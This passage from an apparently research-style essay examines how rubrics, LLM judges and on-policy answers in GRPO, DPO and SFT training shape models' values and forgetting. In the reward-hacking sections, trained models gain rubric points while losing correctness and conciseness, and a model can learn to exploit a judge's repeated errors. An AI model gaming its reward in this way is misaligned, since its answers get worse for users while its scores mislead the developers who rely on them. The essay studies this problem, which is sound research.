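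Comparing attempts can't reveal that a criterion is missing from a rubric if all the attempts share the same fault. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe a revised rubric that accepted a mistake common to all three models they used. If every model tends to support immigration, comparing their answers won't show that the rubric needs a criterion about balance.

### Reward hacking and judging errors

Training can worsen a quality that has zero weight in the rubric, because a model can sacrifice it to gain points elsewhere. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect separately from errors by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies then checked the results.

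To measure judging errors, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three other models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

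The strong judge did not solve the other problem. When the three checking models saw the rubric, they preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the *original* model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
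| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

In a sample of 500 of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% to criteria that require the judge to check correctness or that prohibit something. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The HealthBench rubrics, which doctors wrote, show a smaller imbalance of the same kind, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

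Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also trained only one model in each setting. Models that judge without a rubric also have their own biases, perhaps including one toward shorter answers. But the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from whether they were given the rubric.

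Plesner and colleagues are more optimistic about the effect of judges' errors alone. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with up to 12 different judges, and had three expensive models grade the results. An inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced models that scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge available for each test. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the expensive models.

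A judge's agreement with the expensive models did not reliably predict how well training went. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had nearly the same agreement score, about 0.76 out of 1. Training with Gemma as judge gave one of the best results, while the Qwen model trained with itself as judge ended up worse than before training. This may be because the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Random errors partly cancel over many answers, but a model can learn to exploit an error the judge makes every time. Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds.

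The two studies are compatible because a cheap judge isn't necessarily weak. Plesner's team also used rubrics to grade the finished models, so their results concern how well a judge must apply a rubric and would not reveal qualities the rubric omits.

### Generated and expert criteria

If most rubrics have similar omissions, a developer might try changing who writes them. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric writers on HealthBench. A model trained with doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the rubrics were written by a model without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%. Access to an expert's answer thus seems to have mattered more than whether an expert wrote the criteria.

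Rubrics that work equally well in training may still rank answers differently. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same answers with generated rubrics and with expert ones. On HealthBench, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.388 (1 means identical rankings) for their own method, the best of those they tested. The eight models that wrote the answers were all fairly capable, so many of the differences between answers were probably small. Even so, replacing the doctors' criteria with generated ones would often change which answer scores best.

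To isolate the effect of the rubric, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with the same prompts, judge and GRPO settings, changing only the system that generated the rubrics. On 500 new HealthBench prompts, the model trained with their rubrics finished 4.5% ahead of the one trained with rubrics from the strongest rival generator. The content of the rubrics probably explains the gap, although the researchers report only one training run for each generator.

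The way their system selects criteria could also introduce a bias unnoticed. A strong and a weak model answer each prompt, and the system favours criteria that the strong model meets more often. It deletes any criterion on which the weak model clearly does better. This makes sense for medical accuracy, but suppose the strong model usually declines to take sides on abortion while the weak one argues a position. A criterion that rewards taking a position would then count as misaligned, and the strong model's neutrality would enter the rubric without anyone having chosen it.

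*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that writes the rubric. This model writes criteria for a prompt, and a second model, the judge, uses them to choose between two answers. The writer earns a reward of 1 when the judge's choice matches the stored preference label, and the researchers alternate between training the writer and training the judge. Their system did 4.7% better on average than earlier ones on tests of reward models. Training selected the rubric's wording because it helped to predict labels, even though the rubric reads like a statement of principles. If raters had favoured flattering answers, a criterion such as "The answer is encouraging" would have earned the same reward. One algorithm therefore produces the rubric that another uses as its reward.

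### Using the rubric without a score

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. In the paper's experiments, models met far more of the criteria when the rubric was in their prompt. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, went from 33% to 78% on medical questions. The method trains a model to answer as if it had seen the rubric.

The model under training first answers a prompt $x$ without the rubric. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the prompt, the rubric $R$ and this answer, and at each point gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, by minimising

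$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,R,y_{<t})\Big)\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The formula contains no reward. The frozen copy acts much like the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the general objective, except that it is given the rubric. The formula also has no weights on the criteria, so when warmth and caution conflict, the frozen model's own tendencies determine the balance.

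Across four models, this method raised scores on medical tests by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. Most of these figures come from single runs, and Rezaei and colleagues treat the two methods as equally good. With a stronger judge, GRPO did better on science, scoring 39.2 against 35.9.

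The answers differed more than the scores did. On the Qwen-2.5 models, GRPO's best versions wrote answers 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. In one check, a language model judged medical claims, and the share it found false rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO but only to 35.1% with the new method. Both methods used the same rubrics, prompts and starting model, so the criteria alone can't explain the extra length and errors, and using them to compute a score must have contributed. But the new method also increased the number of claims per answer, from 15.8 to 25.8, which suggests that the criteria themselves lead a model to say more.

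The same text has served as a reward function, a way of labelling data, the output of a trained model and part of a prompt. Whether a rubric is data or algorithm depends on how the developer uses it, not on its wording.

### Whether rubrics make value choices open to dispute

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models. Their case is strong in small examples. A patients' organisation could read the rubric with weights 5, 3 and 2 and object that warmth deserves more than 2 points. With a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons, it would first have to work out how much warmth counts. The organisation could also criticise written instructions to raters, but raters may interpret them in ways nobody records, whereas a judge model can give a verdict on each criterion.

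Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The response must answer directly, without excessive information, and in a tone that suits the request, "whether it requires professionalism, friendliness, formality, or neutrality." They wanted to prevent reward hacking, but the requirement also sets a standard of good manners for 130,000 prompts. Even at that scale, anyone can read the requirement and disagree with it.

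Most criteria won't get that kind of attention. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues contain about 155,000 criteria. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 430 hours, and the reader would still have to notice what was missing. If the developer published the rubrics, critics could examine a random sample or search for every criterion that mentions abortion, which would be an improvement over a file of unexplained preferences.

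But even a published weight can mislead readers about a criterion's influence. The 5 points for accuracy made no difference when both answers were accurate, and dividing by the standard deviation removed the difference between a narrow lead and a wide one. Under the implicit method, which gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results, the judge combines the criteria in a way that no document describes. Publishing a rubric therefore lets people dispute the intended values, but they also need examples of how the trained model behaves when those values conflict. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. This review would catch more mistakes if the experts also saw the answers that the rubrics reward.

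### What the three tests imply for rubrics

A bias towards something a criterion names, such as advice to see a doctor, fails the strict and practical tests because the rubric's author can delete the criterion, lower its weight or write the opposite.

The tilt towards long, complete answers also fails the strict test, since a rubric could contain only prohibitions and a word limit. It is more likely to pass the practical test. Rubrics by language models and by doctors both gave most of their weight to things an answer should contain, so switching from one to the other might weaken the tilt without removing it. Nobody has shown that rubric writers can't strike a different balance, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues list testing this as a next step. Like the length bonus, this tilt would probably favour answers that cover many arguments rather than one side of an issue.

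The weighted sum passes the conventional test because it is a common default with known alternatives, such as a veto, a single overall mark and self-distillation. A doctor who can edit the criteria but not the code can't choose between these methods. Extracting checklists from instructions may create a tilt towards compliance, which would also pass the test because developers could add criteria from another source.

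To find out how much of a model's political tilt comes from the criteria and how much from how training uses them, researchers could ask groups with different politics to write rubrics for the same contested questions. Each group would write one version that mainly lists what an answer should contain and another that gives equal weight to what it should avoid. The researchers would then train the same model on every version with a weighted sum, with a veto and with self-distillation. People who had not seen the rubrics would judge the results for stance and quality. If the models' stances matched the rubric writers' politics under every method, the tilt would come from the criteria. If only the weighted sum moved models in the same direction regardless of who wrote the rubric, the tilt would come from the way the criteria are combined.

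## Answers written by the model under training

In methods such as GRPO, the model under training writes the answers, and a rubric can reward only what the model writes. These answers depend on the model's current parameters, which depend on its earlier answers and the scores they received. If a tilt in the model's values enters through these answers, it is unclear whether to attribute it to the algorithm or the data.

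### Reinforcement learning as weighted imitation

For one prompt, the average reward is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Changing the parameters affects this sum only through the probabilities. Because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big].$$

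This is the *policy gradient*. SFT moves the parameters along $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$. The two formulas differ only in where the answers come from and how they are weighted, so a reinforcement learning step resembles SFT on the model's own answers, weighted by reward.

Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1. When GRPO subtracts the group's average, below-average answers get a negative weight. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also use a simpler version in which correct answers have a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0. As they note, this is the same as sampling from the model and doing SFT on its correct answers.

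An engineer could therefore save eight answers and their weights in a file, and a colleague who ran weighted SFT on that file would get the same update. But the engineer can't write the file for the second step until the first update is done, because that update changes which answers the model will give.

### Answers too rare to reward

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) imagine users who write to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose a service's users want the religious answer, so religious answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, but the model writes a religious answer only 1% of the time. The chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one religious answer is $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%.

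| Probability of the better answer | Groups of 8 that include it | Groups of 64 that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

In the other 92% of groups of eight, every answer earns 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If the reward also gave points for warmth, the model would learn about warmth from those groups, but it still wouldn't learn anything about religion.

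The tilting formula doesn't predict this difficulty. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the religious answer 99.6% of the time, however rarely the developers sample it. But training has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it. In a table with one adjustable score per answer, SFT on a stored copy of the religious answer would raise its score by 0.99 units in the first step, while the policy gradient would raise it by an average of 0.0099, a hundredth as much.

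The model can still learn the rare answer. Over 10,000 similar prompts, about 770 groups would include it, and each success would make the next more likely. Developers can also add stored examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an old behaviour becomes so rare during training that batches sampled from the model no longer contain it. In the paper's simplified setting, mixing in stored examples of that behaviour solves the problem without changing the overall objective.

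### Candidate sets with one outlook

When a model writes the answers that raters compare, the raters seldom see rare answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this by surveying 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and running a parallel test on 21 language models.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One was a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The other three typically differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance.

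People in every country disagreed widely. The models' answers to the same prompts in English were almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that these answers matched only 41% of human preferences. They calculated this figure by averaging each person's and each model's positions on both dimensions, then counting the people who were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores.

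The figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. Each person's position also depends on perhaps seven choices per dimension, and fewer after that exclusion, so some of the spread among people must be due to chance. But when the researchers put the default answers back in, many people in every country still preferred survival-oriented answers, and preferences between traditional and secular answers remained balanced.

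The models' shared outlook limits what raters can express. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, as expected if each answer had about a 4% chance of being traditional. Raising the sampling temperature makes the choice of words more random, but a model can phrase the same outlook in many ways, and the higher temperature did not reliably help.

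They then asked each model to write all four answers together, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction didn't mention religion or tradition, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers, but rarely did so by default.

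### Training on the two kinds of candidate set

To test whether this affects learning, the researchers took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate answers. A GPT-4o judge then labelled the answers according to one chosen value, for example by always preferring the more traditional answer. The table shows how often the same judge found Llama 3.3 70B's answers more traditional after training than before, with 50% meaning no change.

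| Training method | Four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B | Answers from 21 models | Four varied answers requested together from Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

SFT and DPO had no effect when the answers were drawn independently from the model itself, even though the judge always preferred the more traditional answer. The labels were consistent, but most of the answers being compared hardly differed in the relevant value. Using 21 models helped only a little, because their outlooks were similar.

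GRPO did better than DPO on the model's independent answers. It keeps sampling during training and has the judge score the new answers, so it can reinforce any rare traditional answer it samples. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 51.2% in the same setting, compared with 82.7% after training on varied answers.

Using the same judge to label the data and score the results could exaggerate the gains. Zhang and colleagues reply that they wanted to compare candidate sets, and that the judge's errors affect all of them. The GRPO runs are harder to compare because some needed a stronger KL penalty to keep the model from collapsing into refusals or answering "no" to almost everything. But in the 70-billion-parameter runs shown above, the penalty was 0.05 for both sets written by Llama, so it can't explain the difference between 61.6% and 79.4%.

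When a prompt asks for "diverse values", the model selects which values to include, so a point of view it doesn't generate will still be missing. It may also force values into answers where they don't belong. The team used this technique to collect its Community Alignment dataset, and Movva and colleagues found answers there that mentioned sustainability when it was irrelevant. Because the model writes the answers jointly, the guarantees that Gölz and colleagues proved for independently drawn pairs don't apply.

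### Fresh answers and stored ones

DPO can learn from answers that other models wrote long ago or from answers that the model under training has just written. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared the two. The stored answers came from UltraFeedback, the same reward model labelled both sets, and the score was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. After one round of training, the scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

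| Model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +9.45 | +3.14 |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.58 | +12.65 |
| Phi-2 | −1.60 | +0.16 |

Training order also mattered. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it was trained on stored answers first and its own answers second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied answers to learn which ones the judge rates well or badly, and that quality matters more than variety once the model can write good answers itself. To test this, they trained Zephyr on a third set of answers, written by Llama 3, which were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own answers did. In the second round, which followed training on the stored set, Llama 3's answers raised the score by 8.6 points,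 compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers and 3.0 for the stored ones.

The first round supports the data view, because who wrote the answers made little difference when neither set was varied. In the second round, Zephyr's own answers had an advantage that the researchers' account doesn't fully explain. The scores are a judge's ratings of general quality, so they are weak evidence about a stance on immigration.

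Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that an idealised DPO step does not directly update an answer that never appears in the data. Two models can therefore minimise the DPO loss equally well and still behave differently on answers outside the dataset. In a real network, training on one answer affects others with similar meanings. In the researchers' test, a response similar to the preferred one also became more probable.

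Kim and colleagues recommend collecting new answers as the model improves. This would help when the stored data lacks bad answers that the model often writes, but not when the model never writes a good answer, such as the religious reply in the earlier example.

### Why fresh answers change a model less

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at older ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning and SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but SFT damaged unrelated skills much more. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

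Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a task can be done correctly in many ways. They prove that, under certain conditions and with a reward of 1 or 0, the policy gradient leads to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. That policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the incorrect ones.

Suppose a model writes an accurate answer in favour of immigration 60% of the time, an accurate answer against it 20% of the time, and an answer with a factual error 20% of the time. If the reward depends only on accuracy, the error-free policy nearest to the original model supports immigration in 75% of its answers and opposes it in 25%, which is the same three-to-one ratio as before. If another laboratory uses SFT on accurate answers by a different model that opposes immigration 70% of the time, the trained model would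 oppose it just as often. Both methods remove the errors, but SFT also replaces the model's own lean with its teacher's.

Reinforcement learning may even strengthen the original lean. The proof treats training as repeatedly selecting the correct answers and refitting the model to them, but ordinary gradient steps behave differently. If each of the three answers has one adjustable score, the first step raises the supportive answer's score by 0.12 and the opposing answer's by only 0.04, because the model writes the supportive one more often. The ratio of supportive to opposing answers then rises above three to one, although the reward does not depend on stance.

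Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether a suitable dataset could give SFT the same advantage. In one test, a small network had to answer a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and a picture of an odd digit with any odd digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When SFT used the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to answer, it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

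These results favour the data view, since the loss was SFT throughout. But making the training data required either calculating the ideal labels from the starting network's own probabilities or running reinforcement learning first to produce the outputs.

### Later tests of the explanation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to follow detailed instructions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score by 25.2 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 27.8. GRPO raised the score by 18.4 points and lowered that average by 3.4. The other tasks included two safety tests, so forgetting can affect safety as well as skills such as arithmetic.

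To find the cause, the researchers removed the KL penalty, which made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's comparison to the group average also caused little forgetting. With SFT, a model that learned from correct answers it had written before training still forgot a great deal, but it forgot little or nothing if it wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data.

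In both cases, the same model wrote the answers and the loss function was the same. Whether an answer is on-policy therefore depends on the model's current parameters as well as the text. As training changes those parameters, an answer can stop being on-policy even though its text stays the same. A permanent label in the dataset couldn't record this property, so it is odd to classify it as data.

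It is less certain that KL divergence explains the forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the two were not always linked in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models whose outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount on a different measure. The model trained on stored answers retained 83% of its earlier performance, while the one trained on its own answers with a teacher's guidance retained 95%.

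Other work suggests that better data could remove much of SFT's disadvantage. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT reinforces only the strategies its examples demonstrate, while reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has. But the damage from SFT also depended on how well the teacher suited the student. Examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, given enough examples from a suitable source.

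Developers can also correct for stale answers in two ways. As *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) explains, some researchers change the SFT loss by weighting each example so that the update resembles an on-policy one. The paper's method keeps the loss unchanged and uses sampling to make the stored answers more like the model's own. The first approach looks like a change to the algorithm and the second like a change to the data, but both aim to bring SFT closer to on-policy training.

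### From one model's reward to the next model's data

Developers also often reuse a model's answers to train its successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a probable case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

Many of the goblins came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which told the model to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style, and suggested a feedback loop. Some links in it have stronger evidence than others:

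| Link in the loop | What OpenAI observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words | In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem | little |
| The words became more common during Nerdy training | Their frequency rose | that this reward caused the rise |
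| The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality | Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt | that the habit transferred from one to the other |
| The model's answers carried the words into later SFT data | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with creature words | how many came from earlier models trained with this reward |
| The SFT data made the next model use them more | GPT-5.5 used them more than GPT-5.4, though it never had the Nerdy personality | that the SFT data caused the increase |

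The last inference is the weakest because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the same reward may still have been in use. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but it published no run in which it did only one of these. We therefore can't tell how much of the habit each change would have removed on its own.

If OpenAI's account is right, the habit began as an effect of the reward and then became part of the data. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5 could find the goblins in its SFT examples and blame the dataset, while one who started with the earlier models would blame the reward.

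A bias in a model's values could spread in the same way. Suppose a reward for a friendly tone happens to favour answers that support immigration, and the company uses those answers to train its next model. The political lean could persist even after engineers delete the reward. It would also be harder to find, because there is no single word to search for. Even the goblin filter required some judgement, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Deleting the examples that display a trait also may not remove it, as the DeepMind team found with Gemini.

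### Whether self-written answers are just data

Defenders of the data view can point out that developers can store, inspect and filter self-written answers like any other texts. OpenAI did so when it investigated the goblins. Shenfeld and colleagues also showed that ordinary SFT on the right texts can reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on forgetting. In principle, somebody with the starting parameters and a complete record of the answers, weights and random choices could replay a whole training run as a series of weighted SFT steps.

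That argument works for a finished run, but it is less useful for predicting what would happen if a developer changed something. If an engineer raises $\beta$ or removes one answer at step 100, the model will write different answers from then on, and the rest of the old record no longer applies. Comparing the effects of algorithm and data in a two-by-two table requires changing one while holding the other fixed. With on-policy sampling, researchers can hold the prompts and the reward fixed, but not the answers.

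Filtering can be seen as a change to the reward as well as to the data. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, discarding a correct answer before the update has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

An auditor who inspects the data can see only what the model wrote. In the example about grief, the auditor might read every answer and find nothing objectionable. To notice that 92% of the groups had no religious answer, the auditor would have to know that some users wanted one. Zhang and colleagues found the gap by surveying people about answers that the models seldom gave on their own.

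It therefore seems best to treat self-written answers as data when asking how a particular model acquired its lean, and as a product of the algorithm, the starting model and the prompts when asking how to prevent it. The second question usually matters more to a developer, who can't edit the answers before the model writes them.

### The three tests and the model's own answers

The tilt towards secular answers fails the strict test, because prompts that explicitly asked for religious advice would produce religious answers, which raters could then reward.

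The tilt passes the practical test only if the developer can replace the raters but can't change how the candidates are written. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment acted like a group of raters who all preferred traditional answers. Even so, neither SFT nor DPO moved the model when the candidates were drawn independently from Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who could only hire new raters therefore couldn't remove the tilt, and switching to another of the 21 models probably wouldn't help much. But adding one sentence to the instructions for writing candidates produced a large change. GRPO is a partial exception, since it moved the larger model somewhat even without varied candidates.

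This tilt also has a named direction, unlike the loss of information in pairwise comparisons or the tendency of rubrics to reward long answers. The direction comes from the models' earlier training, though, and it varies. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

Independent sampling passes the conventional test because it is a common default and developers know of alternatives, such as asking for varied answers together or mixing in stored ones. Reusing a model's answers to train its successor also passes if developers do it out of habit, without checking what the earlier rewards favoured.

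Researchers could separate the effect of the answers from the effect of writing them during training by starting with two versions of a model that lean in opposite directions on immigration. Both would train on the same prompts, with a reward that ignores stance, while the researchers recorded every answer and its weight. A fresh copy of each starting model would then train on the other model's record. If the copies ended up with the stance of the record, the answers would be responsible, but if they kept their original lean, the starting model would matter more than the texts. The researchers could repeat the experiment with rewards that favour one side and with stored examples of the rarer stance mixed in, to find out how many examples the reward needs to overcome the starting model's original lean.
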